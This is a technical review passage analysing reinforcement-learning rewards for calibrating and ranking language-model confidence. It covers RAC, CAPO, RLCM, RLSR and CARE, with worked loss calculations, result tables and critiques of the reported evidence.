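RAC's second loss compares answers to the same question with the original image and with a damaged copy. The damage is one of eight kinds, including noise, fog and heavy compression, and has a severity s from 0 to 1. The model answers each version eight times. Cui and colleagues pair the first completion for one version with the first for the other, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, the loss is

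max(0, c_damaged − c_clean + m + αs)

Here m is the smallest amount by which confidence on the clean image should exceed confidence on the damaged one, and α sets how fast the required difference grows with the damage. With m = 0.05 and α = 0.2, for example, confidence on an image at severity 0.4 should be at least 0.13 lower than on the clean image. If the confidences are 0.80 on the clean image and 0.75 on the damaged one, the difference is 0.05 and the loss is 0.08.

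This loss does not depend on whether either answer is right. That is reasonable if damage makes the questions harder, but in these tests it made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with GRPO alone, scored 63.0% on clean images and 61.8% on severely damaged ones. A calibrated model's average confidence would therefore have fallen by about one percentage point, but the loss requires a drop that depends only on the severity of the damage.

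### Higher accuracy, untested order

Cui and colleagues trained three open models with each loss alone and with both together. The results below are averages over six sets of multiple-choice questions and over clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged images.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | GRPO | 0.438 | 0.359 | 0.386 |
| | + corruption loss | 0.520 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
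| | + ranking loss | 0.557 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| | + both | 0.544 | 0.311 | 0.316 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 0.514 | 0.329 | 0.349 |
| | + corruption loss | 0.508 | 0.305 | 0.326 |
| | + ranking loss | 0.544 | 0.340 | 0.359 |
| | + both | 0.580 | 0.294 | 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 0.626 | 0.330 | 0.342 |
| | + corruption loss | 0.620 | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| | + ranking loss | 0.656 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
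| | + both | 0.634 | 0.284 | 0.300 |

The ranking loss alone raised the accuracy of all three models, by 11.9 points for InternVL and 3 points for each Qwen model. Cui and colleagues attribute these gains to the models learning to tell good reasoning from bad. But the corruption loss alone raised InternVL's accuracy by 8.2 points without using any correctness labels, so much of InternVL's gain might have another cause, such as an unusually poor run with GRPO alone.

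On both Qwen models, the ranking loss alone made ECE slightly worse. Adding the corruption loss cut the 7B model's ECE from 0.340 to 0.284 but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Compared with GRPO alone, training with both losses lowered ECE by 0.053 on clean images and by 0.046 on severely damaged ones, so the improvement looks more like a general reduction in overconfidence than a response to damage. The results are also sensitive to the weight of the corruption loss. When it was raised from 0.3 to 0.4, accuracy fell to 0.589 and ECE rose again.

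Cui and colleagues don't report AUROC, within-question discrimination or any other measure of order, so it is untested whether the ranking loss taught the models to rank their answers. The Brier scores aren't encouraging, since with the ranking loss alone the 7B model scored 0.352, slightly worse than the 0.344 it would have had by stating a confidence of 1.0 for every answer.

In the Qwen results, the ranking loss raised accuracy by exactly 0.030, and ECE and the Brier score by exactly 0.010 each, for both models and at all three levels of damage. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce the same differences to three decimal places in all 18 comparisons. Until someone repeats these runs, the Qwen rows are weak evidence about the ranking loss's effect.

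### GRPO already compares pairs

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, began with a problem they saw during GRPO training on mathematics. As accuracy rose, the models got worse at ordering their answers to the same question. The confidence in this work isn't a stated number. It comes from the probability the model gives to its own text, averaged over the tokens:

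L = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

L is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and falls as the text becomes less probable. Many papers instead use perplexity, e^(−L), which is low when confidence is high.

They explain the decline by rewriting GRPO's update. They use the version without division by the standard deviation, in which each completion's advantage is its reward R minus the group mean. The update moves the model in the direction that raises the sum of advantage times L. For a group of G completions with rewards of 0 or 1, this sum can be written in terms of pairs:

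Σ (R − mean R) × L = (1 ÷ G) × Σ (L_right − L_wrong)

The sum on the right runs over every right-wrong pair. Each GRPO update therefore pushes the average gap t = L_right − L_wrong upward, which is the same as minimizing a loss of −t on every pair. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also derives a pairwise form of GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, reach the equivalent result that the update points from the average wrong completion towards the average right one.

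GRPO's loss and AUROC both compare right-wrong pairs, but AUROC depends only on whether the gap t is positive, while the loss −t also depends on its size. A lower GRPO loss therefore doesn't always mean a better ranking. Suppose a group has two right completions and one wrong one. If both gaps are +0.3, the order is perfect, and the average loss is −0.30. If the gaps are +0.9 and −0.2, one of the two pairs is in the wrong order, but the average loss is −0.35, which is better because the large gap on one pair outweighs the reversal of the other.

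A loss is consistent with AUROC if minimizing it always maximizes AUROC. The loss −t isn't consistent. If the average gap is positive, multiplying every L by 10 makes the loss ten times as negative without changing the order. Repeating this lowers the loss without limit while AUROC stays the same.

The theory comes from *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012), which states that a loss on t is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a negative slope at t = 0. The loss −t meets these conditions as worded, but the proof assumes that some scoring of the answers reaches the lowest loss, and −t has no lowest value. So the scaling argument, rather than the stated conditions, rules out −t.

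Inconsistency means that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the order, not that it will make the order worse. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute the actual decline to GRPO's tendency to make a model's answers more uniform, which raises the probability of wrong completions along with right ones. Their equivalence treats the sampled completions as fixed, so it describes one update at a time. Over a whole run, wrong completions that become improbable stop appearing in the samples, and unlike in the scaling argument, the loss can't fall forever.

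### A loss that concentrates on reversed pairs

CAPO replaces −t with a logistic loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ was 0.6 for the smaller of two models and 0.5 for the larger. With τ = 0.5, gaps of +0.3 and +0.3 give an average loss of 0.44, and gaps of +0.9 and −0.2 give 0.53, so the loss is lower in the case where both pairs are in the correct order.

Each pair pushes its two completions apart with a force proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(t/τ)). This value is close to 1 when the pair is badly reversed, 0.5 when it is tied, and close to 0 when the gap is wide in the right direction. A right completion's advantage is the sum of the forces from its pairs with wrong completions, and a wrong completion's advantage is minus the sum from its pairs with right ones. The next table uses τ = 0.5 and leaves out a constant factor.

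| Completion | L | GRPO advantage | CAPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | −0.10 | +0.5 | +0.65 |
| Right | −0.50 | +0.5 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | −0.20 | −0.5 | −1.10 |
| Wrong | −0.80 | −0.5 | −0.55 |

GRPO treats both right completions alike and both wrong ones alike. CAPO gives a larger upward push to the right completion with lower confidence and a larger downward push to the wrong completion with higher confidence.

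Consistency only describes what happens when the loss is near its minimum. When the gaps are small compared with τ, the logistic curve is almost straight, so, as with −t, reversing one pair can lower the average loss if it widens the gap on another. Gaps of +0.1 and +0.1 give an average loss of 0.60, while gaps of +0.5 and −0.1 give 0.56. Wang, Lou and colleagues also cite a bound on how far AUROC can be from its best value. The idea is that every reversed pair has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the share of reversed pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. At an average loss of 0.44, this only guarantees that at most 63% of the pairs are reversed.

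RAC's loss also has a theoretical weakness. It is a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there, and Gao and Zhou prove that hinge losses aren't consistent with AUROC in general. Suppose a model can distinguish three equally common kinds of completion, with chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 of being right. The best AUROC requires three different confidences. But the model minimizes the hinge loss by giving the first two kinds the same confidence and the third 0.05 more. Raising the middle kind above the lowest would lower the loss between those two, but the top kind would then have to rise to keep its 0.05 lead over the middle kind. That would increase the loss whenever a completion of the lowest kind is right and one of the top kind is wrong.

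The hinge loss is consistent if the model can distinguish right completions from wrong ones with certainty. The bound that Wang, Lou and colleagues cite also covers only this case. They apply it because a checker gives every completion a definite label, but the model is usually still uncertain about which completions are right.

### Lucky guesses and near misses

A correctness label depends only on the final answer, so CAPO includes a filter that is meant to remove right answers with bad reasoning and wrong answers with mostly good reasoning. The filter uses each completion's perplexity under the original model, before training. A right completion with a perplexity above 2.5 gets no update of its own, because it is likely to be a lucky guess. A wrong completion with a perplexity below 1.05 also gets no update of its own, because its reasoning is likely to be nearly correct.

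Without this filter, the model's outputs became increasingly random during training, and accuracy stalled or fell. But adding the filter to ordinary GRPO didn't improve AUROC, so the new loss was necessary for the gains in ranking. A drawback of the second rule is that it exempts some fluent, confident errors, the kind that most need correcting to improve ranking.

### CAPO's results

Wang, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight completions for each. They tested the models on six sets of problems, computing AUROC for each problem and then averaging. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems for US high-school students, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. The larger model's was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. Accuracy with CAPO was about the same as with GRPO or better.

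These are large gains in the kind of ranking that the loss is designed to improve. CAPO also had a higher AUROC than GRPO on the other five sets. The AIME 2025 figures are less precise than they look, because the set has only 30 problems and AUROC can be computed only for those that the model gets right in some completions and wrong in others.

Better ranking also helped in choosing among answers. They sampled 16 completions for each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, added up the probability scores of the completions that gave the same answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. The larger model got 38.3% of the problems right after CAPO, compared with 33.3% after GRPO, and the smaller one got 25.3%, compared with 20.3%. Each five-point difference amounts to three of the 60 problems.

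In selective prediction, the accepted answers were more accurate with CAPO than with GRPO at the same coverage. This suggests that training on pairs from the same problem also improved the ranking of answers across problems, although the loss doesn't compare answers to different problems.

Perplexity is a less convenient measure of confidence than a stated number because it isn't a chance of being right, so a user can't choose a threshold from it without graded examples. It also depends on how predictable the text is, so solutions to different problems may differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to correctness. This is less of a problem when comparing solutions to the same problem, which usually have similar vocabulary and notation. The tests covered only mathematics.

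### Comparing unfinished reasoning

A related method looks for pairs inside a single completion. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off at several points and made it answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that stage. A small network, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations at the same point and estimates its chance of success. Their method, RLCM, rewards the model for

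mean probe confidence where at least half the answers were right − mean probe confidence elsewhere

Suppose the shares of right answers at four points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and the probe's estimates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The margin is the probe's mean estimate for the two high-share points minus its mean for the two low-share points, or 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. In the ablation experiments, the margin is multiplied by 0.1 and added to a reward of 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one. If all the points fall in one group, the other group's mean counts as zero, so a completion with high shares throughout gets a higher reward for higher confidence. The probe is trained separately with a logarithmic score, which keeps its estimates tied to actual success rates.

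On five sets of mathematics problems, average ECE was 0.091 with RLCM and 0.130 with GRPO, for which they trained a similar probe. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.8% and 62.1%. When they replaced the margin with a Brier penalty at the same points, ECE rose from 0.123 to 0.171 on AIME 2025 but was almost equal on AIME 2024. They didn't report AUROC, but they used the confidences to weight votes among completions to the same question. Weighting raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% for RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% for GRPO, which is modest evidence that RLCM's confidences rank completions to the same question better than GRPO's.

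### Groups with nothing to compare

RAC and CAPO learn nothing about order from a group whose completions are all right or all wrong, because it contains no right-wrong pairs. If the model's true success rate is q, the chance that this happens to a group of eight is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. About 44% of groups of eight completions would be entirely right or entirely wrong. The share can be much higher for a weak model. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters initially solved 0.08% of grade-school problems, so 99.4% of its groups would have been entirely wrong. A prompt with three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups contain both right and wrong completions.

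The missing groups matter for ranking because they include a model's most confident mistakes. If all eight completions are wrong and each has a confidence of 0.99, RAC's ranking penalty is zero. The remaining pairs come mostly from questions of medium difficulty. At a success rate of q, a group of eight contains 56 × q(1 − q) right-wrong pairs on average, which is 14 when q is 0.5 and 2.7 when q is 0.95. Someone who can tolerate very few errors will mostly accept answers to questions with high success rates, which contribute few pairs.

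Neither loss ever compares confidences on different questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one eight times each.

| Question | Right completions | Wrong completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 7 at 0.60 | 1 at 0.50 |
| Hard | 1 at 0.95 | 7 at 0.90 |

Within each question, every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and RAC's ranking loss is zero. Across all 16 completions, though, the right answer has the higher confidence in only 15 of the 64 right-wrong pairs, for an AUROC of 0.23. A user who accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.90 would get one right answer and seven wrong ones.

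In selective prediction, a user normally compares answers to different questions. Training a model directly to rank these answers requires a reward computed over a pool of completions from several questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used such a pool and found that keeping its completions recent matters more than making it larger.

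## Ranking answers across questions: RLSR

In selective prediction, AURC measures how well a model ranks its answers to different questions. It is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible fractions of answers accepted. Luo and colleagues turn AURC into a reward called RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward). They compute it over a pool of completions to many questions, so answers to easy and hard questions are ranked together.

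### The weight of each rank

An error counts in every accepted set that includes it, so in place k from the top of N answers it adds 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N to the sum of error rates. Luo and colleagues count ranks from the bottom, so the least confident answer has r = 1 and the most confident has r = N. With the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H₀ = 0, the weight of rank r is

weight = H_N − H_(N−r)

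AURC is the sum of the weights of the wrong answers, divided by N. The weights for the earlier example of four answers, in the orders RWWR and WRRW, are as follows.

| Confidence | Rank from the bottom | Weight | RWWR | WRRW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.08 (25/12) | Right | Wrong |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.08 (13/12) | Wrong | Right |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.58 (7/12) | Wrong | Right |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 (3/12) | Right | Wrong |

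In RWWR, the errors have weights of 13/12 and 7/12, and a quarter of their sum is 41.7%. In WRRW, the weights are 25/12 and 3/12, which gives 58.3%. These are the AURC values found earlier by averaging error rates.

The formula comes from *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024), which also shows that in a large pool the weight approaches −ln(1 − β), where β is the share of the pool with lower confidence. The weight is then about 0.69 in the middle of the pool, 2.30 at the 90th percentile and 4.61 at the 99th. In a pool of 1,536, the top answer has a weight of 7.9, more than eleven times the weight in the middle.

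*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. It proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the number accepted. The weight of rank r is then r/N, so the top answer counts only twice as much as the middle one. RWWR and WRRW both score 31.25%, so AUGRC, like AUROC, does not distinguish between them. AURC's steeper weights suit a user who will accept only the most confident answers, but they make a reward depend heavily on a few completions.

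AURC does have an advantage over AUROC as a training objective. Its weights depend only on rank, so its expected value depends only on each answer's chance of being right. Sorting answers by that chance is therefore always best, even when the labels depend on one another, as they can for completions to the same question. AUROC lacks this guarantee because it divides by the number of right-wrong pairs, which varies with the labels. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that sorting by the true chances always gives the best expected AUROC for two or three answers but can fail for larger sets with dependent labels. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) had already given a counterexample.

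### Rewarding right answers as well

RLSR's reward for an answer is the answer's weight if it is right and minus that weight if it is wrong. A reward of minus AURC would also penalize wrong answers, but it would give every right answer zero, whatever its confidence.

This change doesn't affect which order is best. An accepted set of size k contributes 1/k to the weight of each of its k answers, or 1 in total, so the N weights add up to N. The average reward over the pool is therefore

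average reward = 1 − 2 × AURC

For RWWR, this is (25 − 13 − 7 + 3) ÷ 48 = 0.167, and for WRRW it is −0.167. Any order that minimizes AURC also maximizes the average reward.

The change does affect training, because GRPO rewards each completion separately. When a right answer rises in the ranking, it pushes other answers down, which lowers AURC if they are wrong. Only the signed version increases the right answer's own reward for this. Luo and colleagues trained a model with each version on 6,000 HotpotQA questions. The signed version produced a larger gap between the mean confidences of right and wrong answers, on both the training questions and 500 held-out ones.

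### Pooling before subtracting the baseline

At each step, Luo and colleagues sample 32 completions for each of 48 questions, rank all 1,536 by confidence and assign the rewards. They then subtract each question's mean reward, as in ordinary GRPO. A pool of two questions with two completions each shows the effect.

| Question | Label | Confidence | Reward | Reward minus question mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
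| A | Right | 0.9 | +2.08 | +0.75 |
| A | Right | 0.6 | +0.58 | −0.75 |
| B | Wrong | 0.8 | −1.08 | −0.42 |
| B | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.42 |

The update favors higher confidence on question A and lower on question B. RAC and CAPO would get no training signal about order from these groups, but RLCR would, since its reward always depends on confidence.

Luo and colleagues pool completions from different questions before ranking them, so the reward for a completion depends on how its confidence compares with confidences on other questions. If they ranked each question's completions separately, question A's rewards would be the same for confidences of 0.3 and 0.2 as for 0.9 and 0.6. They then subtract each question's mean reward, which removes the bonus that all completions to an easy question would otherwise share, so the update doesn't raise the probability of a completion just because its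 question was easy.

A larger pool also gives a better estimate of where a confidence ranks among all the answers the model might give. Zhou and colleagues show that errors in this estimate affect the weights most near the top of the ranking. By their approximate formula, the typical error in the weight at the 90th percentile, where the weight is 2.30, is about 0.46 with a pool of 32 and 0.08 with a pool of 1,536.

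### Why RLSR pushes confidence to the extremes

Luo and colleagues do not apply the expected-reward test to RLSR, but the calculation follows directly from their formula. Hold the other answers in the pool fixed, and suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and a rank with weight w. Its expected reward is

q × w − (1 − q) × w = (2q − 1) × w

The weight rises with rank, so whatever the other confidences are, an answer with q above one half does best at the top of the pool, and one with q below one half does best at the bottom. The best confidence is therefore 1 for an answer with a 0.55 chance of being right, the same as for one with a 0.95 chance, so RLSR fails the test.

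This is compatible with the earlier result that RLSR's average reward is highest when the model sorts its answers by q, because the average includes the effect on other answers. Suppose an answer with q = 0.55 moves from second place to first, ahead of one with q = 0.95. The top two weights differ by 1, so the 0.55 answer gains 0.10 in expected reward and the 0.95 answer loses 0.90. The pool as a whole loses 0.80, but GRPO credits the 0.55 answer with its own gain and not with the other answer's loss.

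RLSR passes the other part of the test, because the best expected reward rises with q and giving a deliberately wrong answer never increases the expected reward. But the incentive to improve an answer is very weak when q is below one half. At the bottom of a pool of 1,536, a right answer earns only 0.0007 and a wrong one loses the same amount, so a model that has learned to give its doubtful answers very low confidence gains almost nothing by improving them. Under RLCR, by contrast, increasing q from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the best expected reward from 0.01 to 0.16.

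The reported confidences partly fit this prediction. On the HotpotQA questions that the RLVR, RLCR and RLSR models all got right or all got wrong, the RLSR model's mean confidence was 0.89 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong, a gap of 0.37. The RLCR model's means were 0.45 and 0.39, a gap of only 0.06. A reward that favors extremes should widen the gap in this way. But the means don't show how extreme the individual confidences were, because a mean of 0.52 on wrong answers could come from about half of them at 1 and half at 0, or from values spread in between.

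Results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, show that training did not push the model's stated confidences all the way to the extremes. The RLSR model got at least 57% of these questions right, so at least 14% of its answers must have had a better-than-even chance of being right. (Even if 14% were certain to be right and the rest had a one-half chance, accuracy would be only 57%.) Yet the model stated a confidence of 1.0 for only 3% of its answers.

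### Better order, worse calibration

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems, using the same settings for every method.

| Training and test questions | RLVR AURC | RLCR AURC | RLSR AURC | RLCR ECE | RLSR ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, tested on two versions of HotpotQA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
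| Mathematics, tested on three mathematics datasets | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

In all four comparisons, RLSR had the best AURC but a worse ECE than RLCR. It also did best on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks unlike anything in either training set. After mathematics training, its AURC on MBPP was 0.32, compared with 0.36 for RLCR.

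To judge the size of these gains, we need to know what AURC a perfect order would give. If a model's error rate is e, a random order gives an AURC of about e, and an order that puts every right answer first gives

e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

For an error rate of 0.56, roughly that of the RLVR model on HotpotQA, a perfect order has an AURC of 0.20. If the RLSR model had the same error rate, its AURC of 0.44 was about a third of the way from a random order's AURC to a perfect order's.

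Most of the HotpotQA gain came from the version with missing paragraphs, where AURC was 0.44 for RLSR and 0.55 for RLCR. On the ordinary version, the scores were 0.44 and 0.46. There, the RLSR model got 56.0% of its most confident tenth of answers right, compared with 59.2% of its most confident half. The tenth contains only 100 answers, so the difference may be noise, but a model that ranked well at the top would have been clearly more accurate on the tenth than on the half. The expected-reward calculation predicts this weakness, because RLSR does not reward the model for stating more confidence in an answer with a 0.95 chance of being correct than in one with a 0.55 chance.

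RLSR's advantage over RLCR shrank under other conditions. When Luo and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA tests five times with some randomness in the sampling, the difference in AURC fell from 0.07 to 0.03. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.02. On the four general-knowledge and reasoning datasets graded by a language model, the difference was 0.04 with the original grader but 0.02 and 0.01 with two others. RLSR still came first in each case.

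The RLCR baseline also seems weaker than the original RLCR model. In Luo and colleagues' runs on the questions with missing paragraphs, the baseline got 47% right among the half of its answers it was more confident in. Damani and colleagues reported 62.1% accuracy over all answers in their HotpotQA test. At that accuracy, even ranking the answers at random would give an AURC of about 0.38, better than RLSR's 0.44. Differences in the test questions or the grading might explain part of the gap. Luo and colleagues also trained only small add-ons to the model's weights, which may have limited how much the model could learn with any of the methods.

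### A medical test with a target accuracy

For a more realistic test, Luo and colleagues set a target accuracy of 75% on MedQA, where all the methods got between 57% and 59% of questions right. They used 1,272 graded questions to find the lowest confidence threshold that met the target, then applied it to 1,273 new questions. No threshold met the target for the RLVR model, whose answers were only 66.6% accurate even at a confidence of 1.0.

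| Method | Threshold | Share of new questions accepted | Accuracy on accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | 0.95 | 1.4% | 72.2% |
| RLSR | 1.0 | 3.0% | 78.9% |

These percentages are based on very few answers. RLSR accepted about 38 and got 30 right, while RLCR accepted about 18 and got 13 right. If one more of those 18 had been right, RLCR would have been above 75%. A 95% confidence interval for RLSR's accuracy runs from about 64% to 89%, so the test doesn't show that RLSR would keep meeting the target.

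A hospital that wanted 90% accuracy also couldn't get it by raising the threshold above 1.0, because all 38 accepted answers have the same confidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing AURC doesn't guarantee good coverage at any particular error rate, and suggest training for a specific rate when the user knows it in advance.

### Pool size or number of steps

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of questions per step and the number of completions per question. The next table gives AURC after training on HotpotQA.

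| Questions × completions | Pool | HotpotQA | Two mathematics datasets | Four other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 × 32 | 1,536 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 × 32 | 512 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 48 × 16 | 768 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 16 | 512 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With smaller pools, results changed little on HotpotQA but were often much worse on mathematics. Noise in the ranking is unlikely to be the cause, because a pool of 1,024 has only about 1.2 times the ranking error of a pool of 1,536, yet AURC on mathematics rose from 0.30 to 0.49. A pool of 768 also did better than one of 1,024, and the two pools of 512 had quite different results.

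Luo and colleagues suspect the cause is forgetting instead. With fewer questions per step, the model takes more steps to cover the same data, and they used no penalty for moving away from the original model. They didn't test RLVR and RLCR with smaller batches, so it isn't clear whether RLSR is unusually sensitive to batch size. But with 32 or 16 questions per step and 32 completions for each, RLSR's average AURC on the six datasets outside HotpotQA was 0.47 or 0.48, no better than RLCR's 0.46 at the original batch size.

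Halving the number of completions per question halves the compute used for sampling. With 48 questions per step, it raised AURC by only 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.01 on the other datasets.

### Agreement as the confidence score

RLSR can use any score that ranks completions, not just stated confidence. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues retrained RLSR and RLCR using the agreement rate among the 32 completions for each question as the score. Reference answers still determined which completions were right. At test time, they measured agreement among eight completions. They did not retrain RLVR, since its reward doesn't use confidence.

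| Method | Stated confidence, HotpotQA | Agreement, HotpotQA | Stated confidence, other datasets | Agreement, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Ranking answers by agreement among sampled completions gave an RLVR model with no confidence training a better AURC than the RLSR model achieved with its stated confidence. Training with RLSR as well improved AURC by only another 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.01 elsewhere. If a user can sample eight completions per question, most of the benefit therefore comes from the extra completions rather than the ranking reward. RLSR's stated confidence is more useful when the user can sample only one.

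Yu and colleagues' agreement-based training also did well in selective prediction, where it had the best result in 22 of 24 comparisons. The comparisons included models trained to state their confidence.

### Is calibration necessary or sufficient?

Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. They are right that it isn't necessary. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that accepting as many answers as possible within a given error rate requires only a score that sorts them by expected error, so the score's values don't matter. But the user still has to find the threshold, which took 1,272 graded questions in the MedQA test.

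Whether calibration is sufficient depends on the definition. An ECE of 0 is not sufficient, as the model that always states 0.6 shows. But Luo and colleagues initially describe perfect calibration more strictly, as confidence that matches the true probability of being right. That is sufficient, because sorting by q gives the best achievable order.

Their illustration shows a perfectly calibrated model that still accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Any model would do this unless it could predict with certainty which answers were right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates this unavoidable uncertainty from ranking error, the loss from accepting answers in the wrong order. Only ranking error is a fault in the confidence scores.

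The same distinction applies to Luo and colleagues' statement that calibration and selection align perfectly only if every right answer gets a confidence of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. That is the condition for a perfect ranking, which is usually out of reach. RLSR has a higher ECE because its reward favors extreme confidences, but better ranking does not always require a higher ECE.

RLCR's Brier penalty is also sensitive to order. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found that AUROC is only weakly associated with the overall Brier score but strongly associated with the part that measures how well a forecast separates the two outcomes. Which reward teaches a better order in practice is an empirical question, and Luo and colleagues' answer may not generalize. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach reimplemented RLSR, it had a worse AURC than RLCR.

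## Confidence relative to an error tolerance: CARE and its comparison of rival rewards

Rodriguez and Rohrbach reimplemented RLSR to compare it with their method, CARE (cross-question abstention reward estimation). CARE is based on selective prediction, in which a user picks an error tolerance that determines a confidence threshold. It gives a reward when the confidence in a correct answer is above the threshold or the confidence in a wrong answer is below it.

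### From a tolerance to a threshold

At each training step, CARE pools completions to several questions and sorts them by stated confidence. For each tolerance r, it finds the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping their error rate at or below r. This threshold defines C@r.

| Confidence | Label | Error rate if the threshold is here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Right | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 0% |
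| 0.85 | Right | 0% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 25% |
| 0.70 | Right | 20% |
| 0.60 | Right | 16.7% |
| 0.50 | Wrong | 28.6% |
| 0.40 | Right | 25% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 33.3% |
| 0.20 | Wrong | 40% |

The confidence threshold τ is 0.85 at an error tolerance of 0%, 0.60 at 20% and 0.40 at 25%. An answer with confidence c earns (c − τ)² if it is right and c is above τ, or if it is wrong and c is below τ. Otherwise it loses that amount. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's example, the threshold is 0.5, so a right answer earns 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3.

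The same answer can receive a positive reward at one error tolerance and a negative one at another. In the pool of ten, the wrong answer with confidence 0.80 receives 0.0025 at a tolerance of 0, because it is just below 0.85. It receives −0.04 at a tolerance of 20% and −0.16 at 25%. CARE averages this coverage reward over seven tolerances from 0 to 25%.

Squaring the distance makes the reward almost flat near the threshold, where a small change in confidence decides whether the user accepts the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, raising the confidence of a right answer from 0.48 to 0.52 adds 0.0008 to its reward. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.84 adds 0.0256, though the user would accept the answer at either confidence. A version with the unsquared distance had a lower C@5 on mathematics (36.1% against 42.4%) but a better AURC on other subjects (34.9% against 37.7%).

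### Rewards for varied confidence values

Models tend to report round-number confidences, so many answers share the same value, and a threshold has to accept or reject them all together. CARE therefore adds two rewards for spreading confidences out, neither of which depends on whether the answer is right.

The entropy reward divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins. If a bin holds a share m of the pool, each completion in it gets 1 − 100m, with a minimum of −1. CARE then squares this value and keeps its sign. A completion therefore gets 0 if its bin holds an even share of the pool (1%), and −1 if its bin holds 2% or more.

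The uniqueness reward depends on the confidence values themselves. If a share n of the pool lies within 0.01 of a completion's confidence, the completion gets a reward of 1 − 2n.

Suppose a third of a pool of 384 completions have a stated confidence of 0.9, and one of them switches to a value with no other completion nearby. Its entropy reward rises from −1 to 0.55 and its uniqueness reward from 0.33 to 0.99. Each of these rewards has a weight of 0.1, so the switch adds about 0.22 to the completion's full reward. The coverage rewards have a total weight of 0.1, and a change of confidence can gain at most 0.1 from them. The full reward also includes 0.5 for a right answer, 0.5 for the correct format and a Brier term with a weight of 0.1.

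### The coverage reward fails the expected-reward test

Let s be the squared distance from the threshold, with a plus sign above it and a minus sign below. A right answer earns s and a wrong one earns −s, so the expected reward has the same form as RLSR's:

(2q − 1) × s

Since s always rises with confidence, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 1 if q is above one half and at 0 if q is below it. The tolerance only moves the threshold and doesn't change this result. For example, suppose the threshold for a 5% tolerance is 0.9, and an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.002 at a confidence of 1 and −0.018 at a confidence of 0.6. The reward is therefore highest when this answer is ranked at the top, although a user who tolerates 5% errors would usually want it well below the threshold.

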